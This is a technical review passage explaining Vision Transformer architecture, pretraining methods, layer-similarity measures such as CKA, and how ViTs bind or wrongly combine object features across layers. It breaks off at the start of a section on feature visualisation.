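# How features form across the layers of Vision Transformers, and where they are wrongly combined

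## How a Vision Transformer builds an image representation

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that treats an image as a set of small square patches. It keeps one vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each patch, and passes all the vectors together through a stack of identically designed layers, each of which updates every vector. The transformer came from language processing, where the vectors stand for words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. After pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images, the ViT matched or beat the convolutional networks that had dominated computer vision.

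The vectors describe pixels at the input, and by the output a simple classifier can use them to tell that the image shows a dog. Researchers study the layers in between to find out which properties of the image appear at which depth, and where the network combines them wrongly, for instance by attaching the colour of one object to the shape of its neighbour.

### From pixels to 197 vectors

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of Vision Transformer (12 layers, 86 million parameters) with 16-pixel patches. It divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels, or 768 numbers. One learned matrix, $E$, turns each patch's numbers into its first vector. In ViT-Base this vector also has 768 entries, so the step need not lose any information, whereas a model with 32-pixel patches must reduce 3,072 numbers to about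 a thousand.

Nothing in such a vector records where in the image the patch lay. The network therefore adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence. It also puts one extra vector at the front, the [CLS] token, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. By the last layer [CLS] serves as the summary of the whole picture. The input to the first layer is then a list of 197 tokens:

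$$z_0 = [\,x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^{196}E\,] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x^n$ is the $n$-th patch written out as a row of numbers. A patch that straddles the edge between a red mug and a white wall goes into a single vector at this point, so a little mixing of objects happens before any layer has run.

### What one layer can do

Each of the 12 layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part consists of 12 heads that work side by side. A head first computes three short vectors (64 numbers each) from every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

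$$q_i = W_Q\hat{x}_i,\qquad k_i = W_K\hat{x}_i,\qquad v_i = W_V\hat{x}_i,\qquad \hat{x}_i=\mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})},\qquad h(x)_i = W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Layer normalisation (LN) brings each vector to a standard scale. The four $W$ matrices are fixed after training, but the network computes the weights $A_{ij}$ separately for each image. Each head has 197 × 197 of these weights, which makes about 5.6 million across the model's 144 heads.

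The layer then adds the output of all its heads to the token, and after that the output of the feed-forward network, a small two-layer network (MLP) with 3,072 hidden units:

$$x'_i = x_i + \sum_{e=1}^{12} h_e(x)_i,\qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x'_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x'_i))$$

Dosovitskiy's team wrote the attention step differently, stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that this is equal to the sum over heads and tokens, which the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) also uses. The additive form makes it easy to see that only attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward network processes each token separately. The feed-forward network's nonlinearity allows a hidden unit to respond to "red and curved"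 together but not to either property alone. However, the network can only combine what attention has already brought to that token. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, conclude that any grouping of patches into objects must happen through attention, since an object usually covers many patches.

Elhage and colleagues call the running vector of a token its residual stream, because every step adds to the vector instead of replacing it. In ViT-B/16 the final vector of a patch is a sum of 157 terms: the initial embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 feed-forward outputs. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has only 768 dimensions, though, and the 36,864 feed-forward hidden units across the 12 layers all pass information through them. In language models, Elhage and colleagues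 saw hints that some heads and units mainly remove earlier content. Their framework carries over to images with one change. Every patch in a ViT can draw on every other patch, while a token in a GPT-style language model can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

### No built-in order from local to global

The design of a convolutional network forces its early layers to be local. If the filters are three pixels wide, a unit in the first layer depends on a 3 × 3 square of pixels, a unit in the second on a 5 × 5 square, and so on. Such a network could hardly detect whole faces before edges.

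A ViT has no such restriction, so its first attention layer can link opposite corners of the image as easily as adjacent patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the design uses the image's two-dimensional layout only to cut the image into patches and to adapt a trained model to a new resolution. The position embeddings start out with no information about which patches are neighbours, but the model learns this during training. Patches that are close together end up with similar embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column.

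"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" measures how far each attention head reaches across an image by averaging the distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. In the lowest layers, some heads attend to most of the image and others only to a patch's immediate surroundings. The distance grows with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attend widely. The strongly local heads are less pronounced when the transformer follows a convolutional network, which suggests that in a plain ViT these heads learn to do what early convolutions do by design.

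If colour and texture appear in early layers and objects in late ones, that order comes from training. The architecture does prevent a patch token from containing information from outside its patch before the first attention step, and a property that takes several nonlinear steps to compute cannot appear until those steps have run. But the architecture does not otherwise determine what each of the 12 layers (24 in ViT-Large) computes.

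### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. Suppose $d_{\text{red}}$ is the direction for "red". Then the dot product $x_i\cdot d_{\text{red}}$ is large for a token that represents something red and small otherwise, and the whole token is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

$$x_i \approx \sum_k a_k\, d_k$$

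The idea that features are directions in the stream is a working hypothesis. It fits the architecture well, since layers read the stream through linear maps and write to it by addition. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect individual entries to be meaningful, which is why researchers do not simply inspect the 768 entries one at a time. Because all layers share one stream, a direction found at one layer is worth looking for at others, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) points out for language models. A feature need not correspond to a concept that people have named. Some properties, such as whether two patches lie on the same object (which Li's group calls IsSameObject), belong to a pair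 of tokens rather than to either one alone.

### Four ways of training the same network

The features a ViT learns depend much more on its pretraining task than on its architecture. Most of the ViTs that researchers have examined were pretrained on one of four tasks.

In supervised classification, people label the training images, and a small classifier predicts the label from the final [CLS] vector. The usual dataset is ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Each image has one label, even if it contains several objects.

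DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), trains without labels. It takes two large crops of each image, each covering, for example, more than half of it, and several small crops. A "student" network processes all the crops and a "teacher" network processes only the large ones. Training moves the student's output for one crop closer to the teacher's output for a different crop of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output prevent the networks from giving every image the same output. The loss has no term that pushes different images apart, so Caron and colleagues state that it is not contrastive, although Li's group describes it that way.

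*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. Each encoder produces one vector per item. In a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity between the vectors of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ false ones. A batch size of 32,768 gives about a billion false pairs at each step, and nearly all of them combine an image with a caption for an unrelated scene.

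A masked autoencoder (MAE) is trained to fill in missing parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide a random 75 percent of the patches and give the encoder only the remaining 49 of 196. A smaller second network, the decoder, predicts the pixels of the hidden patches, and the loss is the squared error on those pixels. They hide so much because the network could easily predict a single missing patch from its neighbours without recognising objects. They discard the decoder after training.

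In supervised classification and DINO, the loss depends only on the final [CLS] vector. Patch tokens affect that vector through attention, but the last layer's patch outputs don't affect the loss, so training doesn't directly require late patch tokens to represent the content of their own patches. MAE's loss, by contrast, measures prediction error patch by patch.

One result from the MAE work also suggests that layers at the same depth are not always comparable across models. He and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen output of the encoder. Its ImageNet accuracy was 65.5 percent when the encoder had been pretrained with a one-layer decoder, and 73.5 percent with an eight-layer decoder. They argue that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, and that a deep decoder takes over this task, leaving the encoder's output more abstract. If they are right,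 the final layers of an MAE encoder and a classifier are at different stages of processing, although both have depth 1.

DINO's training task affects how its attention treats objects. Caron and colleagues found that the attention of the [CLS] token in the last layer traces object outlines, although DINO was trained without labels. The survey *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks made from DINO's attention overlap with the true objects with a Jaccard index (the shared area divided by the combined area) of 45.9, compared with 27.3 for a supervised ViT.

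Most studies of internal layers use these four methods or DINOv2, a larger DINO trained on about 142 million images. Newer encoders combine training methods. SigLIP2, the image encoder in many current vision-language models, combines image–text matching with captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction, according to the summary in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) applies the DINO approach at larger scale and adds a remedy for a known problem in long training runs, where the maps made by arranging patch tokens in their image positions get worse.

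### Binding and misintegration

Misintegration means combining features wrongly, either by joining features that should stay separate or by failing to join features that belong together. Few papers use the word. The more common terms are "binding error" and "binding failure", where binding means representing which patches or attributes belong to the same object.

The idea comes from the study of human vision. In 1982 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published a paper on illusory conjunctions, in which a person perceives correct features in the wrong combination, such as the colour of one object on the shape of another. Li's group also mentions Balint's syndrome, a neurological condition in which patients still perceive features but can no longer bind them. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple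 form of the problem in artificial networks to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

A small example contains most of the difficulty. Let a network represent a scene by adding up one vector for each attribute present: $r$ for red, $b$ for blue, $s$ for square, $c$ for circle. Then

$$\text{red square and blue circle: } (r+s)+(b+c)$$
$$\text{blue square and red circle: } (b+s)+(r+c)$$

The order of addition makes no difference, so both scenes get the same code, and no later computation can tell them apart. Von der Malsburg called this the "superposition catastrophe", and Greff and colleagues illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear. Classifiers trained to detect red, blue, square or circle in such a code would each be right every time, so high accuracy on single attributes is not evidence of binding.

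One way to avoid this ambiguity is to give each combination of attributes its own direction, but the number of directions grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 directions when coded separately and 100 when coded in pairs, and adding a third attribute with ten values raises the 100 to 1,000. The other way is to keep the objects in separate vectors. A ViT does this from the start if the objects lie in different patches. The square's token holds $r+s$ and the circle's holds $b+c$, so it is clear which colour belongs to which shape.

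The ambiguity can return in any attention head, because a head averages tokens. If [CLS] gives equal weight to the two patches, the head's output, ignoring normalisation, is $W_OW_V\left(\tfrac12(r+s)+\tfrac12(b+c)\right)$, which is the same ambiguous code. Position embeddings alone do not help, because adding "left" to one token and "right" to the other only adds two more terms to the sum. The architecture allows binding in several ways but does not guarantee it. Unequal attention weights preserve information about the pairing, because red and square then appear at one strength and blue and circle at another. Two heads can also each attend to a different object and write into separate parts of the residual stream. A feed-forward layer can also form a "red square" feature inside the patch token before any averaging takes place.

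Greff and colleagues argue that ordinary networks have a binding problem because their architecture and weights, both fixed at training time, largely determine how information flows. This explanation fits a ViT less well because its attention weights change with every image. Li and colleagues report further doubts from cognitive science about binding in ViTs, including that a ViT has no recurrence, meaning no loop in which it could refine an initial estimate of the objects. They reply that training could still produce a signal for which patches belong together, because such a signal would help the network predict.

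The evidence on ViTs bears on five kinds of misintegration:

- Wrong grouping of patches. The network treats parts of two objects as one, or splits one object into pieces.
- Attributes given to the wrong object, as with the square and the circle. Image generators make a related mistake when the prompt asks for a dog in sunglasses and a cat in a sun-hat and both animals end up wearing both.
- Arrangement of parts ignored. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 with no position embeddings, so that it received its patches as an unordered bag. With five labelled images per class it still reached 61.4 percent on ImageNet, against 64.2 percent for the normal model. That does not mean the normal model ignores arrangement, but it does mean that naming the object in an ImageNet picture puts little pressure on a network to use it.
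- Local content overwritten by global content. Some patch tokens stop describing their own patch and carry information about the whole image instead. In SigLIP2, *RADIO1D* (2026) found three tokens that are far better than the rest at predicting the class of the image. The remedy in DINOv3, Gram anchoring, holds the similarities between patch tokens close to those in an earlier checkpoint. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested it together with a variant that took its reference from a DINO model. In ViT-Base the variant made it much easier to match points across two views of a scene, with mixed effects on how well one could recover a patch's appearance. In ViT-Large it improved the recovery of appearance in deep layers, with no consistent gain in matching. Keeping the relations between patches and keeping what each patch looks like are evidently separate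 problems.
- Loss when the network pools its tokens into one vector. The patch tokens may keep two objects apart while the summary does not. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a plain average of the final patch tokens classifies images about as well as [CLS] does, once the learning rate suits it. For a task with one label per image an average is enough, so such a task gives no warning when the average has lost track of which colour went with which shape.

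## Comparing whole layers with one another

Researchers can measure how much a representation changes between two layers without knowing which features it contains. They began doing this with ViTs within a year of the architecture's publication, and found that representations change with depth differently in a ViT than in a convolutional network.

### Centred kernel alignment

Two layers may differ in width, and a network that stores "red" in one direction at layer 3 may store it in another at layer 9, so comparing activations entry by entry is unreliable. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how two layers arrange the same images. Pass $m$ images through the network, write the activations of one layer as the $m$ rows of a matrix $X$ and those of the other as the rows of $Y$, and subtract the mean from each column. The matrix $XX^\top$ then holds the dot product of every pair of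 images at the first layer, and $YY^\top$ holds the same for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. An equivalent form is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a measure for neural networks. They had a good reason to prefer it. If the same network is trained twice from different random starting weights, layer 5 of one copy ought to match layer 5 of the other. CKA found such matches where older measures failed, according to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network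 Representations* (2021).

Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by one constant, doesn't change CKA. Stretching some directions more than others does, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out. Both high and low scores are therefore easy to misread.

Suppose two layers both represent whether a scene is indoors or outdoors, along a direction with variance 10. Each layer also has ten weaker features with variance 1, and the first layer's ten are uncorrelated with the second's. Half of each layer's variance is then in features the other layer lacks, but CKA is still $100/110\approx0.91$. The formula squares the variances, so the one strong shared feature outweighs the ten weak ones. If instead both layers have the same two features, with variances 10 and 1 in the first layer and 1 and 10 in the second,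 CKA is only $20/101\approx0.20$, although a linear classifier could read both features from either layer.

A high CKA score means that two layers arrange the images similarly along their strongest directions. The information about which colour goes with which shape may well lie in weak directions, so a network could gain or lose it between the two layers with hardly any effect on the score. Identifying which features changed requires a finer tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary.

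### Layer maps of supervised ViTs

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) computed CKA between every pair of layers in several ViTs and in ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. Most of the models had been trained to classify the about 300 million labelled images in the JFT-300M dataset. In the ResNets, early layers resembled one another and late layers resembled one another, but the two groups had little in common. Similarity was far more even across the ViTs' layers, with considerable similarity between early and late ones.

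The two architectures also progressed at different rates. The lower half of a ResNet's 60 layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The final third of the ViT resembled no part of the ResNet as closely. Raghu's team suspected that these layers mainly work on the [CLS] token, which a ResNet does not have.

One reason for the faster start could be that a ViT's first attention layer already reaches across the image. Raghu and colleagues confirmed Dosovitskiy's finding that the lowest layers mix local and far-reaching heads, then tested whether the far-reaching heads compute anything different. They sorted the first layer's heads by attention distance and compared the outputs of different subsets with early ResNet layers. Similarity fell as attention distance increased. The far-reaching heads therefore compute different features from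 those in early ResNet layers, but the test doesn't show what those features are.

Local heads nevertheless seem to matter. When the team trained the two larger models, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, on ImageNet alone, the lowest layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models classified images much less accurately. The smaller ViT-B/32 did learn local heads from ImageNet alone. Too little data for the model's size explains this pattern better than too little data overall.

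The evenness of the ViT maps comes largely from the skip connections, the additions that form the residual stream. Raghu and colleagues compared the length of the vector that the skip connection carries with the length of the update. In the first half of the network, [CLS] passed through nearly unchanged while the patch tokens received large updates. In the second half it was the other way round. They also trained ViTs with the skip connections removed from one block. Layers before that block then had very little similarity to layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block lowered performance by 4 percent.

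This experiment is stronger evidence than the maps because it changed the network. It also shows that a late layer resembles an early one partly because it still contains the early layer's output, so an even map doesn't mean that the later layers compute little.

The patch tokens also stay tied to their positions in the image. In the final block, a token from the interior of the image was most similar to the pixels of its own patch, while tokens at the border also resembled other border patches. ResNets showed much weaker localisation. Localisation also weakened when Raghu's team trained a ViT to classify from the average of its final tokens instead of from [CLS]. In the highest layer of this averaging model, a linear classifier given only one patch token did about as well as one given all tokens pooled. Classifiers given single patch tokens from the [CLS] model did poorly.

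This is relevant to misintegration because if any single patch token can predict the class of the whole image, then all tokens have taken in a good deal of information from elsewhere, even those on the background or on a second object. The comparison also shows that how a classifier reads the last layer affects how much the patch tokens mix.

Training-set size mainly affected the later layers. With only a small part of JFT-300M (3 percent according to the text, 10 percent according to a figure caption), the lower layers were already very similar to those of a model trained on the full dataset. Higher layers needed much more data to match that model, especially in ViT-L. Linear classifiers on middle layers of the large models were up to 30 percentage points more accurate when the models were trained on JFT-300M than on ImageNet alone. When a pretrained model was adapted to new tasks, its first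 four or five layers changed little, even for medical and satellite images. Early features seem to need relatively little data and to be useful for almost any image.

### Different pretraining, different depth profiles

All the models in that comparison were classifiers. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) examined six ViT-B/16 models. Four were trained with the methods described above: supervised classification, CLIP, DINO and MAE. The fifth, MoCo v3, learns to pick out another view of the same image from among views of different images. The sixth, BEiT, hides patches as MAE does, but it predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch and has no separate decoder.

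All six models had many long-range attention heads in their first layers, then shorter average attention distances around layers 3 to 6. The supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models ended with only long-range heads, while MAE and BEiT kept a mix of short- and long-range heads and a lower average distance. In a larger set of 20 models, the order of local and global processing depended mainly on the pretraining method and hardly on model size or patch size.

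The CKA maps of MAE and BEiT show an X. One stroke is the diagonal found in any such map, since each layer resembles itself and its neighbours. The other shows that layers near the input resemble layers near the output, with the second layer resembling the second-to-last and so on. Walmer and colleagues interpret this as an encoder followed by a decoder inside one network. This is expected for BEiT, whose last layers have to produce predictions for single patches. MAE has a separate decoder, yet the later layers of the larger MAE models also appear to behave like decoder layers. This agrees with He's argument that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, though resemblance in CKA does not prove that the late layers return to the same local features.

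The best layer for a task also varies. The table gives each model's best score on three tasks that need no further training, and the layer that produced it.

| Pretraining | Naming the image's class from its nearest neighbours | Following an object's outline through a video | Matching points between two similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8% (layer 12) | 0.59 (layer 8) | 28.6% (layer 9) |
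| CLIP | 75.8% (layer 12) | 0.60 (layer 9) | 30.7% (layer 8) |
| DINO | 76.1% (layer 12) | 0.60 (layer 12) | 28.3% (layer 9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6% (layer 12) | 0.61 (layer 11) | 25.9% (layer 9) |
| MAE | 45.2% (layer 12) | 0.54 (layer 12) | 22.7% (layer 11) |
| BEiT | 26.8% (layer 8) | 0.58 (layer 9) | 24.1% (layer 8) |

The last layer is best for classifying images in every model except BEiT, but all the models match points best at an earlier layer. Evidently, some information about individual locations becomes harder to use as information about the whole image becomes more accessible.

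Walmer's team also tested objects and parts. They averaged the patch tokens inside each object's human-annotated outline, clustered the averages, and checked how often a cluster contained a single category. This purity rose with depth and peaked around layers 9 to 11, though earlier in BEiT. Because the outlines are given, the test measures whether the network's features identify an object whose extent is already known. A model could score well and still fail to group patches correctly on its own.

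In every model, the overlap between the best head's attention and the main object had roughly peaked by layers 3 to 6, so the models separate foreground from background early. Every model also had heads that attend to a neighbour in one fixed direction, such as the patch directly above. Walmer and colleagues think that ViTs need these heads to test whether two features lie next to each other in a particular arrangement. A head that attends equally in all directions can detect that an eye and a beak are close, but not which is above the other.

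### Separating position from content

A token at the top left of one image has something in common with a token at the top left of any other, whatever the two images show. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates this shared part from the rest. At a given layer, let $a_p(I)$ be the token at place $p$ for image $I$. Then

$$a_p(I)=\mu+\mu_p+c_p(I)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all images and places, $\mu_p$ is the average at place $p$ minus $\mu$, and $c_p(I)$ is whatever remains, which the study calls content. The study applied this to 5,000 ImageNet images in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2-B/14 with registers (extra tokens that hold global information).

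As a check, the researchers trained linear classifiers to predict a token's position in the grid. With the full activations, accuracy was nearly perfect in the early layers of both models. It stayed higher in DINOv2 than in the other model through layers 5 to 8, and fell to about 20 percent in the deepest layers of both, compared with about half a percent for guessing. With the content part alone, accuracy was at chance in every layer, as it should be for a linear classifier after subtracting the averages. Content may still depend on position in some nonlinear way, for instance because photographers tend to put objects in the middle.

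In DINOv2, the position vectors $\mu_p$ formed a slightly curved sheet in every layer, with neighbouring places in the image staying close together, but in the supervised model they had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. If position distinguishes tokens mainly along one line, places that are far apart in the image may lie close together in the representation, which would make it harder to distinguish two similar objects by position.

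Next, the researchers correlated every layer with every other, once with full activations and once with content alone. In DINOv2, the full activations of early and late layers were fairly similar, but removing position eliminated most of this similarity. As in the variance example above, a strong shared position signal made the layers look alike, even though what they represented about the image had changed a great deal. In the supervised ViT, removing position made little difference, and the content of early and late layers remained highly correlated.

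*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* interprets this as a sign that the supervised model mostly refines local content (a sharper "eye"), while DINOv2 places that content in context (an eye within a face). The correlation is only weak evidence for this interpretation, because it too gives most weight to the strongest directions and could stay high despite a small but important change.

The second half of the method looks at attention. A head's score for a pair of tokens before the softmax can be written as a sum over up to 64 separate channels,

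$$q_i\cdot k_j=\sum_m \sigma_m\,(\hat{x}_i\cdot u_m)(\hat{x}_j\cdot v_m)$$

where $u_m$ and $v_m$ are directions from the singular value decomposition of $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $\sigma_m$ is the strength of the channel. Since each token is a sum of average, position and content, each channel's contribution splits into pairings of these parts. Content paired with content accounted for the most in both models, followed by content paired with position. DINOv2 had more of the latter at every layer, and spread its attention over more channels.

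Pairing content with position lets a head select tokens by what they show and where they are, which is one ingredient of binding. However, the study did not test whether either network's behaviour depends on these channels by changing anything inside it. Because the two models differ in training data, patch size and registers as well as training method, comparing them does not isolate the effect of self-supervision.

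### Why attention makes tokens alike

An attention head replaces each token with a weighted average of tokens, which makes the tokens more alike. In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that a network made only of attention layers loses rank doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the token matrix approaches one whose rows are all the same.

Two tokens are enough to see the effect. Let $x_1$ lie on a red square and $x_2$ on a blue circle, and let each token give weight 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other. Leave out the feed-forward network and layer normalisation, and let the value and output matrices pass vectors on unchanged. Then

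$$x_1'=0.7x_1+0.3x_2,\qquad x_2'=0.3x_1+0.7x_2,\qquad x_1'-x_2'=0.4\,(x_1-x_2)$$

Each layer leaves the mean of the two tokens unchanged and shrinks their difference to 0.4 of its size. After 12 such layers, the difference is $0.4^{12}$, or about 0.002 percent, of the original. With fixed weights this decline is exponential. In a real attention layer it can accelerate, because as the tokens become more alike, so do their keys, which pushes the weights towards 0.5 each. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a layer shrinks the difference to 0.2 of its size.

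Adding the input back, as a ViT does, gives

$$x_1'=1.7x_1+0.3x_2,\qquad x_2'=0.3x_1+1.7x_2,\qquad x_1'-x_2'=1.4\,(x_1-x_2)$$

With skip connections, the difference grows by a factor of 1.4 per layer, while the mean doubles. The difference relative to the mean is therefore multiplied by $1.4/2=0.7$ at each layer, and 1.4 percent of it is left after 12 layers. This loss is slower than it would be without skip connections.

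Averaging in attention tends to make tokens more alike, but trained value matrices can reverse this. Suppose averaging shrinks the difference between the tokens for a red square and a blue circle to 0.4 of its size, and the value matrix then triples that difference and halves what the tokens have in common. Once the skip connection adds the original tokens back, the difference has grown by a factor of $1+3\times0.4=2.2$ and the mean by only $1+0.5=1.5$, so the tokens become less alike.

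The feed-forward network can also restore differences, although it processes each token alone. Suppose two tokens have values 0.6 and 0.4 along some direction, and a hidden unit computes $10\max(0,\,x-0.5)$ and adds the result along the same direction. The values become 1.6 and 0.4, so the difference grows from 0.2 to 1.2. But if attention has made the two tokens exactly equal, no feed-forward layer can recover which one was the square, because it applies the same function to every token.

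### Measured similarity between tokens

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, measured how similar an image's patch tokens are to one another at each layer of ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L on ImageNet. He describes three phases in all three models: a "Cliff" at the start, where similarity drops, a "Plateau", where it stays low, and a "Climb" in the last three or four layers, where it rises. He uses both raw similarity, which is the average cosine between pairs of patch tokens, and centred similarity, which is the same average after subtracting the image's mean token from each patch token.

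| | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, before position embeddings | 0.325 | 0.540 | 0.295 |
| Raw, after position embeddings | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.059 |
| Raw, fourth layer from the end | 0.247 | 0.254 | 0.303 |
| Raw, last layer | 0.517 | 0.686 | 0.481 |
| Centred, before position embeddings | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Centred, after position embeddings | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Centred, fourth layer from the end | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.105 |
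| Centred, last layer | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.111 |

Both measures show a clear initial drop because position embeddings add a different vector to each token. When Krishna Kumar removed these embeddings from the trained models, accuracy fell nearly to chance. This is consistent with Dosovitskiy's result, since that model was trained without position embeddings from the start.

Raw similarity clearly rises in the late layers of all three models. The paper defines the phases by centred similarity, however, and only ViT-L has a higher centred similarity at the end than in the middle. In ViT-S, it peaks at 0.084 in the seventh layer and then declines, and in ViT-B, it never exceeds 0.014 after the first layer.

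Centred similarity is also an awkward measure of likeness. Write $c_i$ for the $n$ centred tokens. Their average cosine is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\left(\Bigl\lVert\sum_i \frac{c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert}\Bigr\rVert^2-n\right)$$

Centred tokens add up to zero. If they all have the same length, the sum in this formula is also zero, and the average is $-1/(n-1)$, or −0.005 for 196 patches, no matter how similar the original tokens were. The plateau, at about −0.004, is close to this fixed value and so carries little information. A few unusually long tokens can raise the average above it by pulling the mean towards themselves, which leaves all the other tokens pointing away from the mean in similar directions.

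The raw figures are the better test of the averaging theory. In ViT-S and ViT-B, raw similarity stays roughly level from the third layer to the ninth. Attention alone would raise it throughout, so something in the trained network must be keeping the tokens from becoming more alike until the last few layers.

### The scrambling index and extra depth

Krishna Kumar also measured how much of a patch's original content remains in its own token. At each layer, he trained two linear decoders to reconstruct the initial patch vectors, before position embeddings are added. One decoder used only the patch's own token, and the other used all 196. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting zero. The information scrambling index is the second decoder's score minus the first's. A positive index means that other tokens contain information about the patch that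 a linear decoder can recover.

In ViT-B the index settles between 0.004 and 0.009 after the first few layers. In ViT-S it falls to about −0.001. In ViT-L it drops from 0.022 to 0.006 by the middle of the network and then climbs to 0.031. Krishna Kumar concludes that ViT-L mixes its tokens too much, uses its extra depth to reorganise information, and ends up with worse representations than ViT-B.

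"Worse" here refers to how evenly the class averages are spaced in the last layer. By accuracy, ViT-L is slightly better: a linear classifier on its final [CLS] token reaches 85.5 percent, against 84.2 for ViT-B. ViT-L's classifier accuracy also rises from 42 to 86 percent over the same late layers in which its index climbs, so those layers do not appear to be wasted. The paper also notes that ViT-L needs about ten more layers than ViT-B to reach a similar balance between patch content and class information, but both models reach it about three quarters of the way through, at layer 9 of 12 in ViT-B and layer 19 of 24 in ViT-L. The simplest explanation is that each layer of the deeper model changes the representation less. The study is correlational, as its author says, and an index of 0.031 is small on a scale of 0 to 1.

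The first decoder's scores matter more for misintegration than the index. In ViT-B, a patch's own token yields a score of 0.79 after the first layer, 0.28 after the fourth and 0.05 after the last. Access to all tokens raises the last score only to 0.06. Most of what a linear decoder could recover about the patch's original appearance has therefore been lost or changed into a form that a linear decoder cannot read, rather than moved to a neighbouring token. So the strong correlation between early and late content in the supervised ViT does not mean that patch tokens still describe their pixels.

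A related claim is that the better models bypass [CLS]. In a random walk that follows attention weights from token to token, the share of time spent at [CLS] falls from 50 percent in ViT-B's first layer to 0.4 percent in its last. This shows that the other tokens stop taking in information from [CLS], but [CLS] may still take in information from them. Raghu's finding that [CLS] changes most in the second half of the network suggests that it takes in a great deal.

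### Could likeness blur objects?

When tokens on two objects become more alike, later layers have less difference to separate them by. If the part the tokens share grows, layer normalisation also shrinks their differences in the next layer's input. Small differences are easier to lose among other signals in the residual stream.

A component shared by all tokens does not by itself interfere with attention. Adding the same vector $c$ to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, $q\cdot c$, and the softmax cancels it. Tokens can therefore have a raw similarity of 0.69, as in the last layer of ViT-B, and still be easy to tell apart.

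An average over all pairs also cannot distinguish good grouping from bad. In an image split equally between two objects, the average cosine similarity is about 0.5 if tokens on the same object are identical and tokens on different objects have a similarity of 0. That grouping is perfect, but the average is the same if every pair has a similarity of 0.5, in which case the similarities don't separate the objects at all. Telling these cases apart requires comparing pairs of patches within an object with pairs across objects, or removing the information a token has taken from its surroundings and seeing what the network then gets wrong.

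## Cataloguing the features found at each layer

A similarity score between two layers does not show what either layer represents. To find out, researchers describe what each unit in a layer responds to. They can search for images that strongly activate the unit, use a program to label it with a word, or first express the layer's activations in terms of a larger, learned set of features and describe those features instead.

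### Images that excite a unit

The oldest method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels, step by step, until a chosen unit responds strongly. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, adapted it to ViTs. For unit $i$ in layer $l$ they looked for the image $x$ that maximises the unit's activation summed over all patches,

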